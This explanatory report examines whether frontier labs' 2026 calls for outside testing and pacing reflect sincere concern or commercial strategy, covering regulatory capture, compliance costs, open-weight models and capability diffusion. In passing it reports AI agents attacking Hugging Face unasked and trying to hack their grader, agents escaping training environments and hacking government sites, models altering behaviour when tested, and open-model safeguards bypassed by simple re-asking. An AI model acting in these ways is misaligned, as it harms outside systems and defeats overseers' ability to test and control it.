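# Why frontier AI labs call for outside safety testing: sincere concern, commercial strategy, or both

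## What are the labs asking for, and why are their motives doubted?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that their own systems could endanger people, and they asked for outside testing, closer monitoring, regulation and slower development. A public request of this kind is a safety call. AI companies had made safety calls before, but those of autumn 2026 followed a run of incidents in which AI systems broke into outside computers, and they came while the companies were trying to attract investors before listing on the stock market. People in government, finance and AI research began to argue about the companies' motives.

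### Models and the people who test them

Frontier labs mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse some requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, usually at no charge, and no one can recall the copies.

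OpenAI has released open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its staff deliberately trained gpt-oss further, as a malicious user might, to see whether it could reach a high level of dangerous ability in areas such as biology or hacking. Outside assessors reviewed the method and OpenAI changed parts of it in response, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

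Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper model to imitate its answers. This costs far less than developing the same ability from scratch, so a rival can use it to close much of the gap with a frontier lab.

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the lab tests a model or the lab's safety practices. Evaluators usually give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some test what the model can do, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Sometimes the outsider only reviews the lab's own work. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says a reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or a talent for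 puzzles. In other cases, evaluators use their own methods or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would.

Outsiders who test a finished model have little time with it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. They learn how the model performed on their tests, but much less about how the company trained it or whether staff followed the company's own safety rules.

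An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the lab, with continuing access to its models and staff. The evaluator can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and question employees, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. NPR reported that evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. If so, evidence gathered outside tests becomes more valuable.

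### The requests of autumn 2026

The most detailed call for safety came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had changed his mind about the speed of the field. One was that AI systems were beginning to help build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

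The other development was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

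1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this are legally difficult and will need government support.
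3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

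Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The embedded evaluators were his only concrete pledge. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

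On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this work.

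No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making it law later, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard in *US AI accord*. The voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden's administration obtained from seven companies three years earlier had a similar gap. Some called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing, the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). Amodei signed the new accord but described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns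 day of accelerating ambition*.

### Testing, monitoring, law and pace

The labs are making four requests, which people often discuss as one demand for "AI safety" or "regulation". A lab can want one of them without wanting the others.

In testing before release, outsiders examine one model at one point in time, and someone then decides whether to release it to the public. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models. Labs also voluntarily submit some models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a little-known US federal agency.

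Monitoring inside the lab is continuous and covers models that may never become products. It has drawn interest because several of the incidents of 2026 involved agents that escaped the closed environments in which companies were training them, and a test the week before release would have come too late. Amodei's embedded evaluators and the accord's internal controls are both examples of this kind of monitoring.

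A binding law would reach companies that would not volunteer. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and in November he outlined principles for legislation. He also argues that legislation is slow and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The accord mentions a law only as something that may make sense over time. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

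Of the four requests, a slower pace is the most expensive for a lab, and none of the accord's four layers of control covers it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord although he rejects the call to slow down. He thinks each company should just not release a product it is unsure of.

A lab can also accept more outside scrutiny while speeding up its work. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's openness to evaluators is therefore no evidence that it has slowed down. But the finding doesn't prove that Amodei is acting in bad faith, since the limits he proposed depend on other companies accepting them too.

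### Why people doubt the motive

The companies sell the product they warn about. When a company says its model is dangerously powerful, it is also saying that the model is powerful, and a customer or investor may hear only that part. Quartz made this point about an essay Amodei published in January 2026, describing it as a threat assessment that also read as "a positioning statement".

Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking money from investors. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the document a company needs before it can list its shares. Basu reported that the leaked draft included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's sincerity, because American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks whatever their managers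 privately believe. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

The labs that charge for their models would also benefit from any rule that makes open release harder, because a business that can download a good enough model for free has less reason to pay for a better one. Amodei backs measures against unauthorised distillation of frontier models, which he presents as part of keeping China from overtaking the United States. These measures would also serve this commercial interest by protecting Anthropic's revenue. He also promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

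Associated Press reporters heard several answers when they asked what the labs stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook, said the large companies were using safety to justify building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who once led CAISI, said the labs were not asking for more oversight from that agency and preferred to choose their own evaluators. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, thought talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, is deeply worried about a catastrophe but suspects that the companies' warnings serve to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one.

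Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that his advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

Most of these critics point out that the labs benefit from calling for safety, but that doesn't show that the benefit is their motive. Rolfes has a plausible theory of how such calls could benefit the labs, but he offered no evidence that they were made for that purpose.

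### Three readings

According to the conspiracy reading, the safety calls are insincere and the companies coordinate them to suppress open models and rivals. On this view, outside testing is a requirement that only rich companies can afford to meet.

According to the capability-diffusion explanation, the labs see dangerous abilities first in their own models and expect them to spread within months to other labs, open-weight models and the public. On this view, they ask for mandatory tests for everyone because their own caution protects nobody once others have the same abilities.

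On the mixed-motive reading, a lab's concern about safety is sincere and also serves its interests. Those interests then affect which rules the lab asks for, even if nobody there is lying.

These names are descriptive and imply no judgment. "Conspiracy" here means two claims, that the labs are insincere and that they are coordinating, and either could be true without the other. The same reading may not fit every company.

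### Where motive matters to policy

A self-interested chief executive can still be right that AI systems are dangerous, and outsiders can sometimes check the claim. For example, Transluce, an independent evaluation group, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Legislators can consider that finding without judging Altman's character.

A lab's sincerity doesn't guarantee a good rule. Anthropic may well have wanted honest scrutiny, but it picked an arrangement that makes such scrutiny harder to trust. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work directly, though it wanted pooled or government money in the long run, AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI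 tools to other companies. More than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the day of the announcement asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs.

Motive matters most where outsiders have to take the company's word. The labs hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models, and under the White House accord nobody outside can compel a company to continue its audits once they become expensive or embarrassing. How far a company keeps its promise then depends on what it wanted from making it. Motive would matter less for compliance under a law with inspectors and penalties, but legislators writing that law would still need to know which of the labs' suggested clauses to distrust.

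## What could the labs gain from calling for safety rules?

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists explained how this happens decades before the first frontier lab opened, and their work supports the most serious version of the suspicion that the labs have commercial motives. A lab may also gain from calling for safety rules even if none are adopted.

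### How a rule can pay the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the regulation it wants, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this theory of regulatory capture to AI. A few companies can gain or lose a great deal from the wording of a law, so they pay for lobbyists and lawyers. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses too little to organise opposition. Officials regulating a new technology also depend on the companies for technical knowledge. The companies can recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, and competitors with a different design or less money then struggle to comply.

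Dickinson, a law professor, thinks legislators should rarely write special laws for new technologies. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through a law to head it off. Lobbyists supplied some of the language and worked to soften the bill instead of killing it. The large technology companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he accepts that the law gave users new rights. On his account, regulatory capture requires only that companies press for their own interests and officials rely on their advice.

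In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation in particular is at risk of capture. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, he gives three reasons: the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold most of the power. He expects captured rules to protect those companies and harm smaller developers and the public, and he finds several proposals for preventing capture inadequate. He also notes that researchers and the public broadly support safety rules. His argument gives legislators a reason to be careful how they write such rules, but it can't show that any particular lab is trying to capture the rules.

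Capture can also mean weak enforcement. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts how the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, federal investigators found falsified safety records and inspection reports that officials had approved without scrutiny. An AI evaluator who depended on a lab's goodwill could fail in the same way.

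Under the definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, industry influence is regulatory capture only if it results in a policy that goes against the public interest. A lab that persuades Congress to pass a law in the public interest therefore hasn't engaged in capture, even if the law makes the lab richer.

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why companies might want strict rules. It showed that a company can gain from an expense imposed on its whole industry, as long as its competitors' costs rise more than its own. The competitors have to raise their prices or sell less, and some of their customers leave. This is safer than a price war because the company doesn't have to sell at a loss and can profit even if no competitor closes.

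Bruce Yandle described this kind of politics in an article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because their lawful competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could please both while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, puts AI safety advocates in the role of the Baptists, which leaves the labs as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but Yandle's two groups were separate, whereas the head of a lab may sincerely fear AI and also sell it.

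### What a $10 million test would cost

The following example is invented. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $10 million outside test before it releases a model.

| Developer's yearly revenue | One test as a share of revenue | The same, if the law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% | No cost |

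The expense would be a tiny share of the largest developer's income but half of the smallest's. If half of every extra dollar the large lab earns is profit, it recovers the $10 million once the law shifts $20 million of customers' spending to it, which is about 0.03% of its revenue. A lab could therefore support the law for purely commercial reasons, even if its managers thought the test was useless.

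The lab gains even more if the law requires a test that it already runs. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

An exemption for small companies removes most of this advantage. In the example, no company that has to take the test spends more than 2% of its revenue on it. California's SB 53 has such an exemption. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but leaves out companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says that Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. A company that hoped compliance costs would hurt its small competitors would have had little reason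 to do either.

The exemption still leaves two problems. The 2% covers only one test, so a developer at the threshold that released four models a year would pay 8% of its revenue, compared with 0.06% for the largest lab. A company with revenue just under $500 million would also have a reason to stay below the threshold. Both problems are much smaller than a charge of 50%, and legislators could reduce them further by phasing in the duty as revenue grows.

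### Duties that no open-weight developer can meet

Open-weight developers couldn't comply with some rules, however much they spent. Suppose the law also requires developers to monitor how people use their models, or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A frontier lab that sells access through its own servers can do both, but an open-weight developer loses that ability once people have downloaded the model.

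An exemption for small developers protects those that release their models openly only while they stay small. Meta, which released its Llama models openly, earns far too much to qualify. A start-up that did the same would lose the exemption once it grew too large, and would then have to close its models or leave the market. Though neutrally worded, the rule would still remove one way of distributing AI. Labs that charge for access would face fewer competitors offering free models. How much they would gain depends on how close those models come to theirs in quality.

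By contrast, an open-weight developer can comply with a duty to test before release, as OpenAI showed by voluntarily testing gpt-oss. Two laws that both count as "AI safety regulation" can therefore have opposite effects on open models.

It is hard to infer motives from the wording of a proposed rule, because a sincere person might also ask for a rule that excludes competitors. Someone who fears that a model could help people build weapons will worry most about copies that nobody can recall. Both that fear and a wish to get rid of free competitors are reasons to ask for a duty to keep control over the model.

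### From Andrew Ng to Joe Lonsdale

Critics have accused AI labs of using safety fears to limit competition since at least 2023. That year, the heads of several labs signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some months later, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google, said that certain large companies were spreading this fear because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Ng appears to still make his argument, judging by a retelling of his views in the gu-log blog post *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026).

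In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published the day before. Clark criticized people who play down how disruptive AI could be and wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

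Amodei answered a week later. He cited the $500 million exemption and pointed out that tens of thousands of start-ups buy Anthropic's models, so harming them would make no sense for the company. He said that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but had supported California's bill because Congress was too slow. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

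Amodei's point about customers is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to start-ups that build apps on Anthropic's model and not to those that compete with Anthropic by training their own. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of start-up. Neither addresses the complaint about open models, which Sacks had not raised in his post.

Observers also doubted Sacks. The article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* noted that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't have made such an enemy for Anthropic. Its reporter heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech and thought he was sincere. That is one listener's impression, but the point about strategy is harder to dismiss, because a company that wants friendly regulators gains little by quarrelling with the administration that would appoint them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic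 reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that AI safety is a mere commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want AI to develop faster.

By November 2025 Sacks was describing a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to turn the public against AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. This is the broadest version of the conspiracy reading, and it doesn't fit well with his attack on Anthropic a month earlier. A company that wants to shut out its competitors has a clear financial motive, but most people who campaign about AI risk have no models to sell, so a plot by the whole movement needs some other explanation. Sacks was still using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" when the labs called for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, the Associated Press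 reported.

Joe Lonsdale's version is more careful. Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir, runs the investment firm 8VC and has invested in Anthropic. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he said at a conference in Austin in September 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He objected mainly to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He also said that safety "is a real thing" and that he was proud of his investment. Rules that protected Anthropic from competition would presumably make Lonsdale richer, so his complaint deserves more weight than the same complaint from a competitor. However, his firm also backs other technology companies, and some of those may want fewer rules.

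Many of the accusers have money at stake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen campaigns against AI regulation, and his firm holds a very large portfolio of AI companies, as Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* pointed out. LeCun's employer gave away the models that he was defending. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because of such interests, and they list LeCun's among their examples. Releasing models openly can also be a way to avoid legal requirements. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final text contains an exemption for it. These interests don't make the accusers wrong, and they aren't enough to discredit a warning about the labs if a lab's own interests aren't enough to discredit its warning about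 AI.

### Four claims inside one accusation

People who call the safety calls a conspiracy are usually making several claims at once:

1. The speakers do not believe their own warnings.
2. The labs coordinate their requests.
3. Open models are the target.
4. The labs profit.

The accusers don't all make the same claims. In 2023 Ng claimed that the fear was a pretext and that open-source models were the target. In his October 2025 post, Sacks accused one company of insincerity, which doesn't involve coordination between labs. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53, so the labs were not acting together on that bill. Lonsdale thinks the two companies would gain too much power, but he doesn't deny the risk.

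Evidence that the labs would profit from safety rules is the easiest to find. It gives little support to claims that they are insincere, colluding or targeting particular competitors, though people often use it that way. A manufacturer of fire doors that campaigns for a stricter fire code would sell more doors under that code even if its owner believed that the doors save lives, had made no agreement with other manufacturers and had no particular competitor in mind.

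A lab can also gain without shutting anyone out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model with a regulator, a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt the system for particular uses. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard and punishes those who miss it. An appropriate standard that binds both the builder and the specialists can leave them all better off than no regulation, because it commits each of them to a level of safety that neither could credibly promise alone. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can produce a worse result than no rule. The model shows that a lab might sensibly ask for a rule that binds itself, but it doesn't cover competition between rival labs, since the builder and the specialists depend on each other and don't compete for the same customers.

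Similar requests are also weak evidence of coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, face similar risks and want money from the same investors, so they could arrive at the same policy independently. Amodei does want the labs to coordinate on standards and pace, and he said so in a published essay. An open proposal could still harm competition, but a complaint about that harm would not require proof of a secret plan.

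The full conspiracy reading requires all four of its claims to be true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If each claim had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the probability of all four would be about 6%. The claims aren't really independent, since people who lie about a danger for money have more reason to agree on a story. That would raise the probability above 6%, though not above 50%.

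### Advertising, distraction and investors

The simplest explanation that doesn't depend on a new law is that safety warnings serve as advertising. Labs can use other people's warnings this way as well as their own. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and called for a pause on development. According to the Associated Press, the companies saw this as an opportunity to highlight their safety work and present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market.

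Advertising explains some warnings better than others. A company buying software to find weaknesses in its network may be impressed to hear that a model is good at hacking, but it will be less pleased to hear that the model's agents attack strangers' computers without instructions, since it could be held responsible for the damage. Amodei built his September essay around such an attack by OpenAI's agents. The story may not have hurt Anthropic with customers choosing between the two companies, but that can't explain why Altman agreed with Amodei. Advertising also doesn't explain why a lab would ask for compulsory inspection, because it can promote its model without being inspected.

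Sarah Shoker's argument about distraction covers more than the use of AI in war. She told the Associated Press that the labs are also more comfortable when people are not discussing mass surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental impact of data centres. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues something similar in 2024. In this researcher's experience, companies steer officials towards chatbots and image generators, and deny any involvement in police or military uses when asked. This helps the companies avoid criticism and avoid giving officials the idea of regulating them for those uses.

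Shoker's explanation fits warnings about the distant future well, but it fits the safety calls of autumn 2026 less well because Amodei used a recent hacking incident as his main evidence. But his three steps don't cover data centres or surveillance, so she may be right about those subjects. To show that the labs intend the distraction, she would need evidence of what they expected the warnings to achieve, because the warnings could have the same effect on public debate even if the labs were entirely sincere.

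Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook thinks the large companies want to appear the safest choice before they list their shares and before the midterm elections, which could bring in politicians keener on regulation. Investors would then prefer them to smaller competitors, and so would companies such as Nvidia and Google, which supply computing power and profit from the deals. A small lab that can't raise money or rent enough chips falls behind, so this preference would protect the large labs from competition even without new laws.

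Neither company had listed by late September 2026. Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus, and Altman had put off OpenAI's listing on safety grounds. Rolfes's explanation fits Anthropic's timing better than OpenAI's, since a company trying to reassure buyers of its shares doesn't usually announce that it isn't ready to sell them. But the Associated Press described the stock market as jittery, and a company might wait for financial reasons and prefer to cite safety. The explanation also doesn't easily account for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told Trump that AI alarmism had gone too far even though Nvidia should gain from the deals Rolfes describes.

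### Choosing an inspector to avoid a law

Another suspicion is that the labs offer voluntary oversight to avoid compulsory oversight. Conrad Stosz, who now works for Transluce, which evaluates models for the large labs, said that the labs prefer to choose their own evaluators. He added that even evaluators were unsure what access Amodei and Altman had in mind. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right that the labs' talk weakens political will, even a vague promise might be useful to them. Politicians can act only while the public demands it, and people stop demanding it once the promises satisfy them.

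Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching wildfire has nothing left to burn. In their account, a lab promises to add certain safeguards if its model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. It says that its evaluations are rigorous enough to detect that level, so the public can rely on the promise. When legislators propose to make such promises binding, the lab says that the science of evaluation is still too young. Officials then work on improving the science with researchers whom the labs often help fund, and this work makes the voluntary promises look more respectable.

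Both halves of the argument appear in the labs' own documents. In 2024, when California was considering the bill SB 1047, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their safety policies, and Anthropic has said its evaluations provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do.

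One innocent explanation is that a test may be good enough to guide a company that can change it next month, but still be a poor thing to write into a statute. Amodei was also warning about detailed rules and didn't reject all legislation. Yew and Judge worry that legislators who look only at the labs' stated purpose will miss the effect on the law, but they don't claim that evaluations are useless or that the labs are lying about their purpose.

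They also compare outside evaluators with the credit rating agencies that Wall Street relied on. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to be generous. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the same weakness, since the lab chose the evaluator and pays it directly.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees an effort to forestall law in the events of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government that August, while much of the technology industry was fighting SB 1047. An industry that wanted to forestall law would behave this way, but the contrast is weaker evidence about any one lab, because "the industry" includes many companies that signed nothing.

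The theory that labs call for safety rules to forestall a law conflicts with the theory that they seek capture through strict rules. A lab that wants to impose costs on its competitors needs a binding law, because they can ignore a voluntary standard, while a lab that wants to avoid a law needs the voluntary standard to succeed. Critics sometimes accuse the labs of both motives, but a lab can't have both for the same rule. It could want a mild law to prevent a severe one, as the technology companies did in California in 2018. Different labs could also have different motives.

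Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening.

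Their reasons are weaker now. One said that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory moats because they had yet to make money from their products. By October 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, according to Amodei. The other thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That cost keeps most companies out, but a competitor can avoid much of it by distillation, which makes a legal barrier more useful to an established lab.

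More recent evidence supports the experts' main fear. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies gain influence over regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justifications were all arguments against rules, namely that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. The researchers counted what journalists had reported and didn't try to measure how much capture takes place, so their figures could miss secret campaigns for strict rules.

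According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with the labs policing themselves and preferred "responsible and thoughtful regulation". A lab that hoped to prevent regulation would be unwise to say this on national television, unless it expected no law to come. A lab that hoped to shape the law in its own favour might say the same thing, as would one that was sincerely worried. All such statements should be read with caution because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

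## Why would the spread of capabilities lead a lab to ask for outside testing?

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model can keep the model off the market, but this protects the public only until another developer releases a model with the same ability. On the capability-diffusion reading, the labs ask for universal tests because they expect another developer to do so within months.

### How one lab's discovery reaches everyone

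In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software, for example to take control of the computer running it. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis that Anthropic published.

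Other developers can reach the same ability in several ways. Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Competitors can learn from published research which methods work and avoid repeating failed experiments. They can also distil a stronger model or further train weights that others have released.

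Once a developer releases the weights of a capable model, anyone with enough computing power can use its capabilities. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

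Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But AISI had a similar result with V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the model occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

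The first lab's caution therefore protects the public only during the diffusion lag, the time between the first model with an ability and the first widely available model with it. AISI calls this "preparation time" for defenders, and how much it helps depends on how fast they can work. If the lag is six months, a company that can update its software in a few weeks gains a great deal, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years gains very little.

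Once other developers catch up, a test helps only if they must take it too and somebody has the power to block the release of a model that fails. Governments could also help by paying for faster repairs or making it harder for followers to buy the chips they need. A lab that expects its discoveries to spread has a good reason to ask for universal testing, but it should also ask for some of these other measures.

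### Three months or eight?

Researchers measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

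The scores behind these averages are uncertain, so the average lag is more reliable than the lag of any one model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch's error range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, wider than the eight-point gap.

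AISI measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. It gave GLM-5.2 (an earlier Z.ai model) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some tasks needed only a technical background, and others needed an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was about four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

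AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a successful attack requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these two comparisons AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the network than this range implies, falling short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

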